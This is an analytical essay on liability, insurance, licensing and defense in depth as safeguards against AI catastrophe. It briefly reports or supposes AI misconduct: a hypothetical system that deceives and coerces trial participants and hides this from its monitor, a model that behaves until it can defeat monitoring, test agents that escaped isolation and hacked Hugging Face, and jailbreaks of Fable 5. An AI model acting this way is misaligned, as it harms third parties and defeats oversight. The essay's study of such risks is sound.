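# Liability, licensing, customer checks and release limits as safeguards against AI catastrophe

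## Layered safeguards and the place of law among them

Liability, licensing, customer checks and release limits are four ways that law and institutions try to prevent AI catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help. Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its system causes. Licensing requires a developer to get a government's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Customer checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking, require sellers to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Release limits restrict who can use a model and for what. Governments impose some of these limits, and developers adopt others voluntarily. All four are legal safeguards, a term that covers all the protections that people and institutions apply, including company policies that no statute requires. Technical safeguards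 are the protections that engineers build into or around the AI system, such as safety training or a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on powerful models that anyone can download, explains that the prevailing approach combines several imperfect safeguards because no single one has proved sufficient. The combination protects less if the safeguards tend to fail on the same occasions.

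### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means building several independent layers of safeguards and never relying on one alone, however robust. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) took this principle from the US nuclear regulator in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They found the approach in fields where failure is very costly, the technology is complex and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong, and they argued that the most advanced AI has all three features.

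Nuclear engineers have developed the idea of layered safeguards furthest. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection, each meant to work when the one before it fails. Careful design and construction should prevent abnormal operation. Control systems catch deviations, and engineered safety systems contain the accidents that designers foresaw. If those fail, plant staff try to manage a severe accident, and if radioactive material escapes, emergency services protect the people outside. The group called the independence of these levels a key element. It also singled out fires, floods and earthquakes, because each can start an accident and simultaneously disable the equipment meant to cope with it.

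Most people know the idea of layered safeguards through an image from Reason (2000), *Human error*, which compared each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and shift over time. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. Harm comes when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. Reason, a psychologist writing for doctors, counted alarms, automatic shutdowns, surgeons, pilots and "procedures and administrative controls" among the slices, so the model included rules from the start. He traced many of the holes to decisions designers and managers had made long before, whose effects could lie dormant for years.

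A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how one event can disable several safeguards at once. On March 22, 1975, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's brochure *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, a worker using a lit candle to look for air leaks set fire to a polyurethane seal around some cables. The plant had emergency cooling systems with backups. But Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that the fire began in the room directly below the control room, where cables ran together, and that as it spread it damaged the cables of both the safety systems and their backups. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and the reactor next to it lost most. Workers saved both cores with equipment not designed for emergencies, at one point rolling spools of electrical cable across open ground to restore power.

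A fire that defeats several barriers in this way is a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several safeguards fail at once. The legal safeguard failed too. Since 1971 a federal rule had called for noncombustible materials "wherever practical", but the seal was combustible. In 1980 the NRC published far more exact rules, which required plants to route the cables of safety equipment away from those of its backups or encase one set in material that would outlast a fire.

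### Independent and correlated failure

The difference that a common cause makes is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that a technical safeguard fails with probability 0.1 and a legal safeguard with probability 0.2, and that harm follows only if both fail. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured the real ones.) Then

P(both fail) = P(technical fails) × P(legal fails, given that the technical one has failed).

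If the two safeguards are independent, the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The second factor stays at 0.2, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, a fifth of what it was without the legal safeguard.

Now suppose that the technical safeguard, the stronger of the two, fails only when the legal one also fails. The second factor becomes 1, and the probability of joint failure rises to 0.1, the same as with no legal safeguard. The law in this example still works 80% of the time, but only when the technical safeguard would have stopped the harm anyway.

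Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If a condition with probability 0.05 defeats both safeguards, and they otherwise fail independently at rates that keep their overall failure probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that both fail is about 0.058. That is nearly three times the 0.02 expected under full independence. The shared condition accounts for 0.05 of it, so improving either safeguard under ordinary conditions would barely reduce the risk of joint failure.

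A less reliable safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a more reliable one if it fails independently of the other safeguards. If the technology fails 10% of the time, adding a law that fails 40% of the time, independently of the technology, lowers the risk to 4%. A law that fails only 20% of the time, but fails whenever the technology does, leaves the risk at 10%.

The gap widens with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagined ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of safety. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. Ee and colleagues recount that this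 bomb had four safety mechanisms, and that the aircraft's breakup and the fall together disabled three of them while the fourth held.

A condition as ordinary as hurry can weaken several safeguards at once. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a hurried technologist who mislabels an X-ray and a hurried surgeon who does not notice. The two are separate checks on paper, but hurry weakens both, so they fail together more often than chance would predict.

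### What law acts on

Technical safeguards for AI act on the model and on its inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international team of experts, describes several, including removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring conversations for signs of misuse. These safeguards have typical weaknesses. Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or by breaking it into small steps that each look innocent.

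A legal safeguard acts on people and organizations, such as the executives who decide whether a model is ready, a customer who wants access to it, an official who can refuse a license, or a supplier who has never touched the model. The same experts count controls on laboratory reagents as part of defense in depth for AI, because someone with a perfect recipe for a pathogen still has to obtain the materials. Legal safeguards fail in quite different ways from other layers. A company may be too poor to pay damages, an agency may have too few inspectors, a customer may use a forged passport, or the law may not reach across a border.

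This gives a first reason to expect the two layers to fail on different occasions. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, has no effect on a reagent supplier who asks for proof of a laboratory affiliation. An agency with too few inspectors does not make a filter worse. Dung and Mai, who studied failure modes that techniques for training safe AI share, left governance out of their analysis, but they thought approaches outside its scope promising partly because they differ so much from the techniques inside it. (A failure mode, in their usage, is a condition under which a safeguard has a non-negligible chance of failing.)

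The nuclear industry offers a precedent for treating institutions as layers of protection. In 2017 the IAEA's advisory group published *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, which applies defense in depth to three layers: the industry, the regulator, and "stakeholders", who include the public and its representatives. If the industry neglects safety, the regulator can shut it down, and if the regulator fails too, the public can apply political pressure. The advisory group insisted that the layers be independent and that no single failure be able to affect them all.

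It wrote this because of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and international reviewers had all been in place. People across these institutions had shared a basic assumption that Japanese plants were safe, and few challenged it. So the fact that two layers act on different things is only a first reason for optimism, because engineers and officials can still believe the same wrong thing or work under the same pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the pace of AI development as one such pressure, since it can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management and also makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern. Economists of safety would add the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. A company in a race has reason to avoid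 this tax whether the safety work is required by law or requested by its own engineers.

### From training to aftermath

The four legal instruments also act at different times. The table sets them beside the technical safeguards of each stage.

| Stage | Technical safeguards | Legal safeguards | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous data, training the model to refuse | A license to train, where a law requires one | Developer, licensing authority |
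| Before release | Fixing weaknesses that tests expose | A license to release, a decision to withhold or stage the release | Developer, licensing authority |
| Use | Filters, monitoring of conversations | KYC, limits on permitted uses, closing of accounts | Developer, resellers, customers |
| Aftermath | Tools that trace AI-generated content | Liability, compensation | Courts, developer, insurers |

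Licensing comes early, when little is lost by stopping and nobody outside the company has the model. Release limits apply at release and throughout use. A developer might first admit a small group of users, or offer the model only through an online service it controls. KYC checks apply when a customer signs up for that service and for as long as they use it. Release limits and KYC both depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, it cannot recall them, and most of the safeguards in the later rows of the table no longer apply.

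Courts impose liability after harm has occurred, when they cannot undo a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Liability is meant to protect people by making developers expect, years earlier, that carelessness will be expensive. It therefore depends more than licensing, customer checks or release limits do on what people believe about the future.

Safety professionals tend to overlook protections that limit the harm after an error. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people in healthcare quality who said they knew Reason's model well. Only 14 recognized that a procedure for softening the consequences of an error could be a slice. Asked how to make a system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers, so the results may not hold for the whole profession. Adding slices is nonetheless the answer that matters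 for AI law, which is an attempt to add them to a stack whose holes engineers have not managed to plug.

### An adversary who looks for the holes

A serious objection to borrowing any of this from nuclear plants and hospitals is that Reason's picture, as Perneger notes, emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. A fire reaches the room where the cables run together only by chance, but a terrorist might look for that room, and so might a capable AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers. Such an adversary can make failures coincide that would never have coincided by chance, so a probability averaged over ordinary conditions badly understates the danger.

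Technical safeguards can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each new wording of a request has a 0.1 chance of slipping past a filter, independently of the others. An attacker who tries fifty wordings has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Adding a second filter with a failure rate of 0.2 raises the average number of tries needed to beat both at once by luck from ten to fifty. But if the attacker can see which filter blocked a request, and can combine a trick that beats one with a trick that beats the other, the average is only fifteen tries, ten for the first filter and five for the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, records that sophisticated attackers keep finding ways past developers' layered defenses.

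One answer is that defense in depth has long been used against adversaries as well as accidents. Military strategists have a long history of using it, and it is also used in computer security to stop attackers. Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity to nuclear power as a model for AI, and one of the three methods they proposed starts from a catalog of attackers' tactics.

In the legal layer, no string of text can make a judge rule wrongly in the way that a prompt can defeat a filter. Attackers cannot retry quickly, and each attempt may leave a name on file. Liability and licensing also target the developer, who still has reasons to be careful even if a terrorist does not care about being sued.

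The reply has limits, because people run courts and agencies, and people can be influenced. A company can lobby a legislature, and a customer can lie on a form. AI systems may add to this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, although it had not yet found widespread use of AI for manipulation in the real world. It also says that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, which matters if officials rely on the test. An adversary who wants to get past both layers has to exploit weaknesses in machines and institutions at once. That is harder than exploiting machines alone, but a patient or wealthy adversary could do it.

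The question is then whether the legal layer adds protection when the technical layer fails, which in the earlier example means whether the second factor stays near 0.2 or rises toward 1. Answering it requires knowing how often a law works when training, filters and monitoring have already let something through, not how often it works in general. That rate may well differ between a court that rules years after the event and a clerk who checks a customer's identity before the first prompt.

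## Liability and compulsory insurance

The more a developer expects to pay for harm it causes, the more it is worth spending on prevention. The relevant law is tort law, which covers nearly every civil wrong except breach of contract, from car accidents to defective products. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to use tort law against AI catastrophes, explained the reasoning to Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a developer sells a product to a customer, some of the risk falls on people who took no part in the sale. Economists call such a cost an externality. If the developer has to pay for it, it has to take that cost into account.

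### From harm to precaution

If an AI system helps run a chemical plant and a leak injures the neighbors, they have to discover that the system contributed to the leak and then choose whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it for industrial use and a third sold it to the plant. Weil explained that in most US states the injured can collect the full award from any one of the companies responsible, which can then recover shares from the others. The neighbors also have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused their injuries and, under the ordinary rule, that the defendant was at fault. A jury then sets the damages. Some claims drop out at every step, and a company that foresees this expects to pay for less harm than it causes. If half the people it injures will never win a judgment, it expects to pay fifty cents for each dollar of harm.

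Fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss. Take a $1 million precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $5 million of expected loss, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Courts rarely do this sum explicitly, and they often look to what the rest of the industry does.

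Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and both Weil and Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend it to advanced AI. Courts would then not have to decide what careful engineering looks like in a field where experts disagree. Developers would also have a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, whereas negligence law requires only established ones.

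Either rule normally leads to compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's loss. US courts add punitive damages only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out that liability alone is enough when companies are rational, well informed and always pay for the harm they cause, because either liability rule then leads them to take every precaution that is worth its cost. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation under less ideal conditions. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only on accidents that have happened. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. Advanced AI gives strong reasons for both, since developers know far more about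 their models than any agency, which favors liability, but the harm could exceed everything they own, which favors regulation.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages that a court could award. To show how large those damages could be, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

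A hypothetical company worth $10 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $100 million precaution would halve the risk.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $5 million |
| Benefit of the precaution | $500 million | $5 million |

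The precaution would cost the company $100 million and benefit society by five times that, but it would save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. The company knows in advance that skipping the precaution is plainly negligent under Hand's formula and that the victims would win. A better judge could not fix the company's incentive, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

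The negligence rule does slightly better than strict liability. A company that takes the precaution is no longer negligent and owes nothing, so it saves $10 million instead of $5 million, but that is still only a tenth of what the precaution costs. For the precaution to pay for itself, the company would need at least $200 billion to lose under strict liability, or at least $100 billion under negligence. Very large companies may have that much to lose for some risks. But once the possible harm exceeds a company's wealth, even greater harm gives it no more incentive to take precautions.

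Shavell added in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such companies engage in too much risky activity, as well as taking too little care. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover harm that they would otherwise leave victims to bear.

A company can also lose its wealth before a court reaches a judgment. Character.AI runs a service where people talk to chatbots, many modeled on celebrities and fictional characters. It reached a valuation of $1 billion in little more than a year, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families brought similar suits, and in 2026 the company agreed to settle five of them. It filed for bankruptcy that October, listing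 assets of $50 million to $100 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million.

The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

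The case is more useful as evidence of what claimants can collect. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer on those terms does not take on the old debts, so anyone with an unpaid claim has to share the sale proceeds with the other creditors. At the December auction, one bidder offered over $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a license and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about a twentieth of the company's old valuation. The platform is to continue under its new owner. Attorneys general from 42 states had moved to block the sale, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, but their concern was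 the privacy of children's chats.

The suits may well have made the service safer while the company was solvent. After families sued, the company added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. Senators and regulators were also pressing it, so the suits don't fully explain the changes. Liability should work roughly this way, by making a company pay for technical safeguards it had gone without. But a company that is running out of money can afford neither safety engineers nor damages, so insolvency is a common cause that can weaken both the technical and the legal safeguard.

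### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposed making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. A smaller accident, which the company can pay for, may reveal the risk first. If that accident could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked.

He imagined an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from its operators and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

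Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gave the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. C_P is this plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if measures that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. In the drug trial, the last fraction is 1 and each participant suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm, so S is a hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million.

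A developer that prevents some small accidents without making catastrophe less likely would lower its compensatory damages but not its expected punitive damages. Weil acknowledges, however, that if the developer prevents every compensable accident, no plaintiff is left to collect punitive damages. A developer could therefore avoid them by training its system not to fail in any visible way, while leaving the catastrophic failure in place.

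The definition of C_T also brings back the judgment-proof problem for rare near misses. Suppose the accident in the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The expected compensable harm would then be $1 million, and the formula would give each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in all. The award has to be this large because the company would pay it only one time in ten, but a company worth $10 billion could not pay it.

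The legal obstacles are considerable. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have been reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to let those damages far exceed compensation, as they do by 200 to 1 in Weil's example. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, added that accidents correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, that courts' estimates of the correlation would be erratic, and that developers might respond to such an indirect signal by hiring better lawyers. On the estimates, Weil replied that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing one system fail. For N, he suggested testing the model to judge whether it could bring about a given catastrophe and how likely it would be to try.

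The objection that some catastrophes give no warning is harder to answer. Weil concedes that his mechanism fails if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that they are. The system in his own example might have behaved honestly until it could do much greater harm. A model able to do that would defeat the engineers' monitoring and leave the courts no small accident to punish, so near-miss damages would give no protection just when the technical safeguards had failed.

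### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make the company pay before any accident. Weil suggests that legislators require coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or investors to put up the capital instead. If the company in the worked example could buy full coverage at a price matching its risk, the precaution would lower its premium by $500 million, so it would spend the $100 million.

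No insurer sells such a policy. Weil told Filan that coverage usually reaches its limit at around $10 billion. A policy of that size, on top of the company's own $10 billion, would raise the benefit of the precaution to about $10 million, still a tenth of its cost. Weil would have insurance cover as much of the risk as insurers will accept, and use punitive damages to address the risk above that limit.

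Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined when insurance nonetheless reduces harm compared with liability alone. Insurers can charge risky customers more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and audited their customers, but others have underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information that might help a plaintiff.

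Trout concluded that insurers can help most with catastrophic risks to people who are not a company's customers. They add less when a product harms its buyers, because buyers already punish the company. He also found that leading AI developers show many of the conditions that insurers might correct, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and too little spending on safety research that rivals could copy. But policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks where insurers would help most, so Trout does not expect the market to solve the problem on its own.

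Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement covering catastrophes but not routine accidents. He wants it to encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A sole insurer would not have to compete for customers by relaxing its conditions. He would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because they would leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, although it did not fund the study. His claims about AI are predictions based on economic theory and the experience of other industries.

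### The state and rival developers as backstops

Governments already back private insurers for some disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators buy insurance up to a limit and the public in effect bears the rest. Weil considers this a bad model for AI because it would relieve developers of the extreme risks they should worry about. He argues that regulators could write rules that made reactors safe, but nobody knows how to write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI. Trout points out that the nuclear program's fees also failed to reward careful operation, because they depended on a plant's maximum power.

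Trout's alternative is a compulsory state program that charges developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would answer regular surveys about how likely each disaster is. To reward honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risks, so the program could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

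An accurate fee would solve the problem in the worked example. The company would owe $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, and nobody would have to collect anything after a catastrophe. The difficulty is setting the fee accurately. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or higher. A fee based on those higher estimates would be at least five times one based on the median. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and his scheme for funding research need more testing.

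If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, Friedman would instead have the other developers cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. US states use a similar arrangement to protect customers of failed insurers. Friedman expects this would lead developers to watch one another more closely, share safety tools and agree on common audits. The arrangement would not necessarily make the responsible company more careless, because the others would pay only after it had exhausted its own money.

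Suppose the worked example had five such companies, each worth $10 billion. The one considering the precaution still saves only $5 million by taking it. Its four rivals now stand to lose $40 billion between them, so the precaution is worth another $20 million to them. Even if the rivals paid the company to act, the total of $25 million would fall well short of $100 million. Sharing helps most with a disaster that would ruin one company but not the whole industry. A larger disaster could bankrupt the careful developers along with the careless one.

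### Centerpiece, gap-filler or safe harbor

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung when he argued that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance. They had given it a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until governments set up proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and they worried that courts would adapt too slowly, that strict liability would hold back innovation, and that irrational developers would press ahead regardless of what they might owe.

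Weil answers that developers take risks with other people's lives because they do not pay for this externality, and that liability would make them pay without requiring an official to know which precautions work. He argues that liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that a government that wants more of AI's benefits should subsidize them openly. He accepts that courts are slow, so he wants legislators to write the new rules in advance. He also thinks insurers would restrain overconfident developers.

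*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists harms that liability would miss even as the centerpiece of AI policy. Nobody could win a suit against a developer for publishing research that led its rivals to race. Damages have little influence on government officials, who respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. A foreign developer may have no assets to seize in the country where people are hurt. Safety research that everyone can copy also needs public money, whatever the liability rule.

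For harms that a company can pay for, Weil's argument is more convincing, since he relies on the people who know the system best. His case weakens as the harm grows. Near-miss damages, insurance premiums and state fees all require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and premiums and fees require that estimate before deployment. A regulator deciding whether to permit a model needs much the same estimate. Liability with these additions therefore shares a weakness with licensing, because a mistaken belief that a model is safe would mislead both the insurer and the regulator. Weil himself describes compulsory insurance as something of a hybrid of liability and regulation.

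In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability in return for other safeguards. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would receive a safe harbor from tort suits over what customers do with their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several private bodies to compete so that better methods can emerge.

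This bargain would remove a layer of protection. The safe harbor covers misuse by customers, so it would shield a developer whose model a terrorist used to plan a biological attack, one of the catastrophes that matter most. It would also remove the threat of a suit, which might have made the developer look harder for weaknesses that the private body overlooked. Weil would instead add regulation to liability, with a clause in each statute stating that compliance does not displace tort claims. A legislature has good reason to include such a clause if it doesn't want the failure of one safeguard to disable another. Ball could answer that certification would improve care more than a distant threat of damages does, which may be true for a company that could not pay them.

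### The law in December 2026

The European Union has moved furthest toward strict liability. Its product liability rules date from 1985 and let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). Under a 2024 revision, the rules cover software, including AI systems, from December 9, 2026, and a commercial supplier is liable even without fault (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Liability can arise from a faulty update or from a failure to supply security updates while the maker still controls the software. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Member states have to write the rules into national law, but five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

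The European Commission proposed a companion liability directive for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while the center-right held that the EU's AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the new law to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also lists harm during testing, before a system goes on sale, among the open questions.

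An accident at OpenAI that summer had made the question pressing. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

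By September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was legally unsettled (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging inadequate safeguards (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *California sued OpenAI*). Senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warned that strict liability might not work and could discourage developers from releasing open models.

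The accident is encouraging for the legal layer in one respect, because OpenAI's failed isolation and its staff's slowness to notice did not stop the victim from detecting the intrusion or the plaintiffs from suing. But Porcaro described the data known to be compromised as fairly benign, mainly the answers to a test of hacking skill, so compensation would be small compared with the harm similar agents could do to a hospital or a power grid. The case resembles the near misses for which Weil designed his formula, but under current US law the plaintiffs would have to prove malice or recklessness to get any punitive damages.

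## Licensing and government review before release

If a company could not pay for the damage a disaster would cause, liability gives it no financial reason to take some precautions. A licensing authority can withhold permission until the company takes them.

### How a license works

A licensing law has to specify who needs a license, what an applicant must show, who decides, and what happens after a refusal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, looked to three American agencies for models. The Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory studies through trials on people to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. For AI, Mark and Scher considered requiring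 approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or opens online access to it. Before starting development, the developer would have to argue that the model would be safe.

In all three industries, a company needs the agency's approval before it can sell its product, so the product stays off the market if the agency is overworked or undecided. Two weaker arrangements let a developer release a model without approval. Under a duty to notify, the developer must tell officials about the model but doesn't need a response. Under a voluntary review, it doesn't have to tell them anything.

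| | License | Duty to notify | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer the law covers | Every developer the law covers | Developers that choose to |
| What the developer does | Shows that the model is safe enough | Reports facts, such as test results | Lets officials examine the model |
| Who decides on release | The authority | The developer | The developer |
| If officials stay silent | No release | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
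| If officials object | Release is illegal | Release is legal | Release is legal |

The United States has tried both weaker forms, mandatory disclosure and voluntary testing. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies disclose information about their most powerful models. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Voluntary testing has lasted longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*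 (2026).

China has a registration requirement that works much like a license. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company has to assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but in practice officials examine the application and the company waits for them to accept it. Under a 2024 technical standard for applicants, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

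The administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so a government can run such a system for a large and growing industry. The system is less impressive as a safeguard against catastrophe, because the tests mostly concern content, such as answers that violate core socialist values, discriminate or infringe someone's rights. Companies also do not have to register models they use only in their own laboratories.

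### The American summer of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as covered, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

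A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic had let the US government and others try to break Fable 5's safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them. The researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

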